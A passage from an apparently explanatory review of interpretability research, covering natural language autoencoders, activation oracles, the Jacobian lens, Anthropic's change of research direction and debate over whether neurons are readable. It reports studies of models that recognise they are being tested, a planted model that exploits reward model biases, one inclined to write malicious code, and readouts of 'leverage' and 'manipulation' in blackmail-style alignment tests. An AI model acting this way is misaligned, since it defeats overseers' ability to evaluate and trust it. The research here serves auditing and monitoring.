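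The measure rose when the researchers steered the model toward recognizing tests and fell when they steered it away, as it should. When they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The descriptions also missed some clear cases. In the blackmail scenario, the model's output mentioned a test more often than the descriptions did. The descriptions did not mention a test even next to the words in the output that stated the suspicion. A description that mentions a test is therefore more informative than one that doesn't.

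A deeper worry is that the verbalizer, itself a capable language model, could add its own inferences to what the activation contains. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are much less able to do this. The preparatory training may add to the problem, because it used summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read. The descriptions may therefore partly reflect Claude's guesses about how language models think. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduced unknown biases, which they did not study closely.

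### A second look at the planted goal

For a test with a known answer, the researchers reused the model from the 2025 auditing game. That model exploits what it believes are the biases of reward models. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, not just that it had odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes.

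In the original game, the successful teams had access to the training data, and a sparse autoencoder trained partly on the incriminating documents. This time the researchers trained both a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on general text only. They then varied what else the agent could search:

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the natural language autoencoder | Effect of adding the sparse autoencoder |
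|---|---|---|
| None | The agent could find the root cause | No reliable gain |
| Early training text, including the invented documents | No benefit, since searching alone worked well | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Success rate rose | No reliable gain |

The first row matters most, because auditors of a real model are unlikely to find its goal written down. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions that referred to this as a known reward model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of reward model bias.

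The comparison still somewhat favored the new tool, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the trained model and its weights already contained what that model had learned from the invented documents. It may partly have been recalling this information instead of reading it from the activation. Recall would be just as useful to an auditor, but it is weaker evidence that the tool reads activations accurately.

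The researchers also trained both autoencoders at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the bias feature. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone who did not already know the answer would have had to try several layers. The tool helped the agent explain the habits it found, but did not significantly increase their number.

### Activation oracles

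In December 2025, Anthropic published work on activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about activations. An auditor with a specific suspicion might prefer to ask an oracle about it. To train one, researchers start with conversations in which an instruction fixes some property, such as that the assistant will bring up paradoxes in quantum mechanics. They record activations from later in the conversation and train the oracle on questions whose answers follow from the instruction.

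Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used question-and-answer training to turn verbalizers for Opus 4.6 into oracles, which did better than a plain copy of Opus 4.6 given the same training. But first training the model to reproduce the text just before an activation, which is simpler and takes less compute, often worked about as well.

Rephrasing a question could also change an oracle's score by about 10%, and some answers were fabricated but stated confidently. For example, when asked why an assistant had responded as it did to a question about getting past electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

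A question can suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian may say yes only because that is plausible, whereas the verbalizer's output mentioned Russian unprompted. The researchers also doubted that anyone would have thought to ask.

### The Jacobian lens

Natural language autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens of text, and the researchers consider anything much longer impractical.

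*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced a much simpler tool. It builds on the logit lens, an older method that applies the unembedding to a middle layer as if it were the last one. The logit lens relies on the assumption that every layer represents information in the same directions. This assumption fails in earlier layers, so the results there are unreadable.

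The Jacobian lens first translates the activation into the directions of the final layer. For layer ℓ, the translation is a matrix:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)

The derivative measures how a small change to the residual stream at token t and layer ℓ affects the final layer at token t′, which is either the same token or a later one. The average covers many pairs of tokens in a thousand sample texts. The lens then scores every word or word fragment in the vocabulary:

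lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the unembedding, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling of the stream. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the activation is (2, 1). In the final layer, (1, 0) stands for "dog" and (0, 1) for "Texas", but the layers in between swap the two dimensions. The logit lens scores "dog" higher. The Jacobian lens first turns (2, 1) into (1, 2), so it scores "Texas" higher.

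A direction can affect the output for reasons specific to one context. Averaging over many texts removes these effects and leaves the direction's general tendency to make the model say a certain word, now or later. The lens therefore reads out concepts that the model is in a position to mention, whether or not it does.

When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. While the model counted, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, the lens listed the next token instead, and in roughly the first third of the model, the lens output was mostly noise.

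The paper argues that these directions work like the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a small store of information that many processes can read. When the researchers suppressed the directions, models still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The researchers take no position on whether this relates to subjective experience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains the comparison to general readers in terms of what the brain can consciously access.

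In alignment tests, the lens listed "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" even when the model's output did not state such thoughts explicitly. It also listed "fake" and "fictional", and removing the directions for those words sometimes led the model to behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. As with the steering of Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, removing a direction may also change behavior for other reasons.

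Researchers had trained problems into two other models. The lens listed "reward" and "bias" in a model that tried to get high scores from reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code. The researchers knew what both problems were in advance, and a word such as "trick" could also appear in a model that is checking for tricks.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence that the lens reads out representations the model uses to decide what to do, and not only to talk about it. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behavior then improved in conversations without interruptions, where words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens. Removing the directions for those words undid most of the improvement.

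The lens is a fixed matrix followed by the model's own last step, so it cannot produce an invented sentence, but its readings can still be wrong or incomplete. It covers only concepts that are single tokens in the vocabulary, though the researchers tried extending it to phrases. A person also has to work out how the listed words relate. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that some token positions contributed very noisy derivatives to the average. Their version sorts the activations into clusters, fits a matrix to each, and largely discards clusters that give poor readings. It was better than the original at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

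The lens's overhead is also low enough to run it all the time. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's analysis of this overhead, found that monitoring added almost none to text generation if it tracked only a small set of words.

Anthropic published invited commentaries with the paper. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues considered the comparison with the brain, and another contributor, Neel Nanda, repeated some of the experiments on an open model. There is still little outside evidence of how useful the lens is. In an informal test posted with *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, the readouts were robust but not yet shown to be better than counting words.

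### From a brain scan to work within 18 months

In April 2025, Amodei described Anthropic's long-run aim for interpretability as a "brain scan" that would probably identify a wide range of problems in a leading model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would "bet strongly" on reaching that point within five to ten years. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

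This aim was already more modest than the hope, stated in 2022, of ruling out dangerous behavior with a complete list of features, because a brain scan can miss things and still be useful. Amodei also knew the dictionaries were far from complete. He estimated in the essay that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, compared with the roughly 30 million found in Claude 3 Sonnet. He still believed the field was close to a breakthrough, largely because of the attribution graphs published the month before.

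In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which described their team's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence), with frequent tests of whether the work helps. They thought the new approach had already proved more promising. Lewis Smith, who had criticized the idea that a list of features could describe a model, was a co-author. The paper's motivating example came from Anthropic, where Jack Lindsey's team had steered Sonnet 4.5 to make it recognize tests less often.

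On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact to produce behavior. Over the previous year, it had turned to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Much of the update is about why safety work needs interpretability now:

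- **Less visible reasoning.** Developers check models partly by reading their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Real incidents.** Lindsey's team has put considerable effort into investigating why models misbehaved, including in an incident during cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute.
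- **Effects of training.** Developers also want to predict how a change in training will affect a model's alignment later.

Lindsey thinks the concern about less visible reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Natural language autoencoders still have much room for improvement. In tests, their descriptions got many details wrong and missed suspicions that the model had stated openly. On a strict reading, the deadline for reliably detecting most problems was then four weeks away, and a tool with these gaps did not meet it.

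### Why the team changed course

The update discusses urgency at greater length than its other explanations and gives specific evidence for it. But urgency alone does not favor short-term work. In 2025, Amodei warned that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and concluded that Anthropic and everyone else should invest more in understanding models. Lindsey started from a similar concern and concluded that the team should put less of its effort into full understanding. The two conclusions are consistent only if full understanding had come to seem further away, or less useful in the time available.

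The 6-to-18-month horizon fits this, because full understanding was unlikely to arrive that soon. The earlier studies fit it too, since dictionaries left much of the model unexplained and attribution graphs gave little insight into most prompts. But those results were already public when Amodei wrote so hopefully, so they cannot have changed the team's priorities at once. The team may have expected faster progress after March 2025 than it got. DeepMind's similar decision suggests that the obstacles were not specific to Anthropic's methods, although the two teams follow each other's work closely and did not reach their views independently.

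Better tools seem less likely to have started the change. The team's priorities began shifting around the end of 2025, months before the papers on natural language autoencoders (May 2026) and the Jacobian lens (July 2026). Both tools were probably results of the change as much as reasons for it. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a design similar to natural language autoencoders in 2023, when Anthropic's team was concentrating on sparse autoencoders. Once the new tools worked, they gave the team a good reason to continue in the new direction.

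The update directly supports only one of the three explanations, urgency. It is plausible that full decomposition proved harder than hoped, but this is an inference from the earlier results and the short horizon. Better tools probably reinforced the change more than they caused it. The update is also a team's account of its own decision, and it does not show how much each consideration counted at the time.

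### What was dropped and what was postponed

The team still breaks models down into their components. In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner were studying which dictionary features change a model's behavior, and in June Der, Kamath and Thompson published a new kind of sparse autoencoder for conversations. The audit of Opus 4.6 used an attribution graph to check what the descriptions suggested about the rigged calculator. The team also continues basic research, at several levels of abstraction, on how models think and generalize from their training.

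The team no longer organizes its work around the goal of fully understanding a model. A tool can be useful for explaining one incident even if it leaves most of the model's computation unexplained. The change also leaves the 2022 proposal without a research program to pursue it. A monitor can detect deception as it happens, and an investigation can explain what the model did, but neither can establish that a model will never deceive anyone.

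Full understanding is better described as postponed than abandoned. Lindsey described it as a long-term agenda and did not call it impossible. An 18-month horizon excludes many projects that might succeed later, and AI might eventually do much of the work.

There are still reasons to study a model's mechanisms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their descriptions show what an activation encodes at one point, but not which algorithm the model uses or how its representations combine across layers. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. A model with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off, may be unable to describe the trigger even though methods that examine its mechanisms can detect it. An auditor who relied only on text readouts could miss the backdoor.

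The most direct defense of the ambitious agenda came from outside Anthropic, shortly before the update. Cammarata, who helped discover the curve detectors in InceptionV1 and now works at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the outlook for mechanistic interpretability may be "far better" than researchers had feared. Cammarata thinks the field misread the early evidence for superposition and turned too soon from the network's own neurons to lists of extracted features. If so, some of the gaps in the earlier studies came from how researchers tried to decompose models, and a program built on neurons might still succeed.

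## The case that neurons were readable after all

Anthropic's team turned to dictionaries because it had concluded that people could not make sense of single neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata challenged that conclusion in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", which he presents as informal research and a working hypothesis. He had helped write "Zoom In", and in 2023 he started an OpenAI project that used AI to explain a language model's neurons. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of those neurons were interpretable. He now thinks most neurons in image and language models are readable, and that researchers can therefore study them directly instead of first training a dictionary.

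### The cat, the car and the dogs

The early case for superposition relied heavily on two examples from InceptionV1. One was the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news article about the essay, Cammarata's team found that this neuron detects a V shape. Fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat also activate it, while round objects such as balls and wheels suppress it.

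Olah and colleagues looked for such a shared shape in 2020 and found none. Cammarata's team attributes the mistake to the images that researchers generated to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The training photographs contain so many cats and dogs that the procedure tended to add whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron was detecting. The team changed the procedure to match how real photographs activate the network, and studied what suppresses the neuron most.

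The other example was the car feature that seemed to spread over several dog neurons. If this was superposition, some later neuron would have to read the dog neurons in combination to recover the car, because a dog activates them too. Cammarata reports that nothing in the network does this. In his account, the neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and has symmetrical sides, which can be true of a car or a dog, and their output goes to separate circuits for each. He adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published one.

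If Cammarata is right, superposition has lost its best-known example in a real network. The toy models are unaffected, since Elhage and colleagues knew which features those networks contained. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* also provides evidence against his view. It applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings. Cammarata's explanation for messy neurons is mainly about late layers, so it does not obviously cover these. But according to 高, he also found that sparse autoencoder features responded to a several times broader range of things than single neurons did. The two studies therefore point to different conclusions about whether sparse autoencoders improve on single neurons.

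### Image models trained again

Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames architectural problems that overloaded the later layers, and says weak tools made the result look worse. He retrained the model with design changes that engineers have since introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the retrained model, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easily interpretable.

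He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had neurons for specific cars. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features together, the small versions should have been much harder to read.

In a more extreme test, the team cut layer 3b, the early layer with the ten curve detectors, from 480 neurons to ten and trained the network from scratch. All ten new neurons were readable but broader. One covered curves and rings, which had previously taken ten curve detectors, and two covered circles.

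This is a weaker test of superposition than it looks, because early layers detect common features and the toy models mixed mostly rare ones. The retrained last layer is better evidence, since later layers detect rarer things. But a language model has to represent far more rare people, places and phrases than an image classifier needs to sort photographs into a fixed set of categories.

The evidence from older image networks is also mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, another early classifier, with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found the components easier to interpret. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet, like InceptionV1, predates the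 improvements that made neurons readable.

### Offshoots instead of unrelated meanings

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining polysemantic neurons come from "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron acquires related meanings, and these acquire related meanings of their own. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

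Under superposition, features share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so the grouping is arbitrary and might differ in another training run. With recursive generalization, the grouping is a clue to what the neuron does.

Plausible links can connect almost anything, so a researcher who sees canola flowers and broccoli in the same neuron's examples can easily invent a path between them. Watching the neuron during training is a better test, because the intermediate meanings should appear in the right order if the path is real. Cammarata says neurons picked up related meanings in this way everywhere he has looked. When he retrained the original InceptionV1 design and followed the least readable neurons he could find, they were doing it too. A blind comparison with examples drawn from different neurons would show how often people find a link where none exists.

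### Qwen3-32B and neurons with two signs

Cammarata also audited Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Its MLP neurons differ from the ReLU neurons of the toy models because each computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, g and u, and multiplies them after a nonlinear step:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU(g) = g × sigmoid(g)

The gate, g, largely determines whether the neuron is active, and u determines the sign. If g is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3, the same values of u give only −0.3 and 0.3. A strongly negative activation subtracts the neuron's usual vector from the stream.

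Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and interpret them separately. In preliminary audits, Cammarata estimated that:

- roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7% have two related jobs
- about 2% to 4% are not yet understood

For comparison, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' 2023 ratings scored 0 out of 14. But the old and new figures come from different models, tools and standards, so much of the difference between them may not reflect a change in the neurons.

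Counting poles instead of neurons also makes a model look cleaner. If 90% of poles had one main job and the two poles of each neuron were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. Those two jobs could still be unrelated, much like the opposite pairs in *Toy Models of Superposition*, so clean poles are compatible with this simple form of superposition.

Cammarata warns against relying too much on the percentages. They depend on how researchers treat weak activations and on whether, for instance, similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. His tool also listed some "unrelated" jobs for that neuron because it used only the preceding text and missed that the next word was often "boat". In small samples of strong activations that he examined more closely, about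 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He included an overall figure partly because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

### Three measurements on one model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026) gave a more systematic account of the claim about language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router chooses the blocks of neurons, or experts, for each token.

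They first tested whether the model depends on its weak activations by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each forward pass. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from unusually strong activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This partly answers the worry about weak activations, because a neuron's least clear responses seem to matter least.

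A 2.9% rise in loss is still not negligible. In the earlier example based on GPT-4, a 10% rise corresponded to training with a tenth of the computing power, so at the same rate a 2.9% rise would correspond to training with about half. The comparison is rough, but it shows that the discarded activations carry some useful information. The study also discusses restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, where g and u are both negative, which suggests that some small values matter for harder tasks.

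To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activated it and how later neurons used its output. They grouped similar circuits into what they call modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

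AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was 95% accurate at telling such passages from random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the activation at each token. Where the neuron was strongly active, using these predictions undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing it.
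- **Writing new text.** Models used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

Writing new text is the most impressive of the three tests, because a description that only summarized old examples might not help produce text that activates the neuron more strongly. Detection is an easier test than the 95% suggests. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of both active and inactive passages. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995. The description would therefore be a poor way to pick out the passages that activate the neuron, even though it was a good guide to the neuron's subject.

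The researchers also used random directions as a baseline. A random direction mixes many neurons, so if neurons are natural units, they should be clearly easier to describe than random directions. If random directions did nearly as well, the result would reflect the skill of the AI agents more than any property of neurons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several standard methods, including sparse autoencoders and causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The abstract of the Goodfire study gives no figure for random directions alongside the 95%, so that number alone is not evidence that neurons are natural units.

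### How many neurons a model needs

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. Instead of fixing the number of neurons, the study allowed a 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
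|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. These dense models, which use every neuron on every token, needed a much larger share than the 7.8% that Goodfire reported for its mixture-of-experts model.

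Part of that gap comes from how Goodfire counted. Its test left one expert untouched because that expert is always in use. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%.

The router may also make neurons look more selective, because an expert sees only the tokens routed to it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not tested this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

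This makes a complete account of an answer much longer, but it doesn't show that the neurons are hard to describe. The cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used an average of 235 features per token, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs over a thousand times as many neurons. The comparison is unfair to neurons in one respect, because the transcoder left much more of the model's computation unexplained. Neurons can also do better on a particular task. As inneratom-ai notes, researchers at Transluce showed in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful to the model.

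### Replies from Anthropic and elsewhere

Anthropic's interpretability team does not appear to have published a direct reply. The closest was a broadly favorable response from the company's fellows program in November 2026. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggest that earlier studies focused too much on what activates a neuron and too little on what it adds to the residual stream.

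One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about John the Evangelist. In both cases, it pushes the model's prediction toward "John", the name these seemingly unrelated topics share. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read neurons' outputs and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The lens could have missed a second concept that has no token of its own. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

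Their work also bears on an old argument for superposition, that models know about more people than they have neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A model could therefore store a fact as a combination of readable neurons, without a separate neuron for that fact.

Outside Anthropic, some of the criticism was harsher. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. His objection could hold even if every percentage in the essay were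 right, because labeling each neuron does not explain how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks what texts Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, such as gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Safety work has to deal with unusual inputs like these, and a neuron's description could be accurate on ordinary text and wrong on them.

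Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The startup develops technology meant to explain why models behave as they do, and Anthropic is one of its backers. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with the company several times in 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was especially interested in Cammarata's work during the talks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire one of four outside groups that would evaluate its models' alignment and safeguards.

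Goodfire benefits if people believe that models are readable, so its results should be tested independently. It used open models, so others can check those results, as inneratom-ai has begun to do. Next, inneratom-ai plans to study the 90% estimate.

### Superposition in the residual stream

Even if every neuron has a single, readable meaning, the residual stream may still contain superposition. Far more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles, and some must overlap.

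Linsefors (*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026) accepts something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefits, and that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. The weight-splitting method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also found fewer active MLP components than there were neurons, whereas one would expect more under superposition.

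Polysemantic neurons and superposition can also occur separately. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways for a neuron to have several meanings without superposition. Features may be at right angles to each other but not line up with neurons, a network may represent features nonlinearly, or it may build representations without distinct features at all. Cammarata's evidence is therefore much stronger as an argument about why neurons in MLP layers looked messy than as an argument that models do not use superposition anywhere.

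Anthropic's team was still describing neurons as polysemantic in August 2026, two months before the essay. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study of a one-layer model, that even perfect features would have to communicate through a residual stream with too few dimensions, so some of the connections between them would be irrelevant or harmful. Readable neurons would have the same problem because they use the same stream.

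### What would change for dictionary learning

If the claim holds for large language models, researchers would not need dictionaries to find the units of an MLP layer. That would remove several of the problems in Anthropic's studies. A model has a fixed number of neurons, so the list of units would not grow with dictionary size or change each time a dictionary was retrained. The neurons perform the layer's computation exactly, so there would be no reconstruction error.

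A list of neurons would also be shorter than a list of dictionary features. inneratom-ai's figures imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, while the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. A complete list of features, the first step of the 2022 safety proposal, might then be possible for MLP layers after all.

Neurons already seem useful for some safety work. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Comparing the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of the original also helped an auditor find hidden behavior. The neuron-based methods need no dictionary or labeled examples.

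Existing experiments with dictionary features would keep much of their value. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature changed what Claude said, whether or not the feature is a basic unit of the model. Dictionaries could also remain useful for finding directions in the residual stream, where the individual entries of the vector have no special meaning. Natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens are other tools for interpreting it.

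A complete list of neurons would not explain attention heads. Researchers would still have to work out which connections between neurons matter, and on which inputs. For the largest Gemma 3 model, that could mean following 286,000 neurons for a single token.
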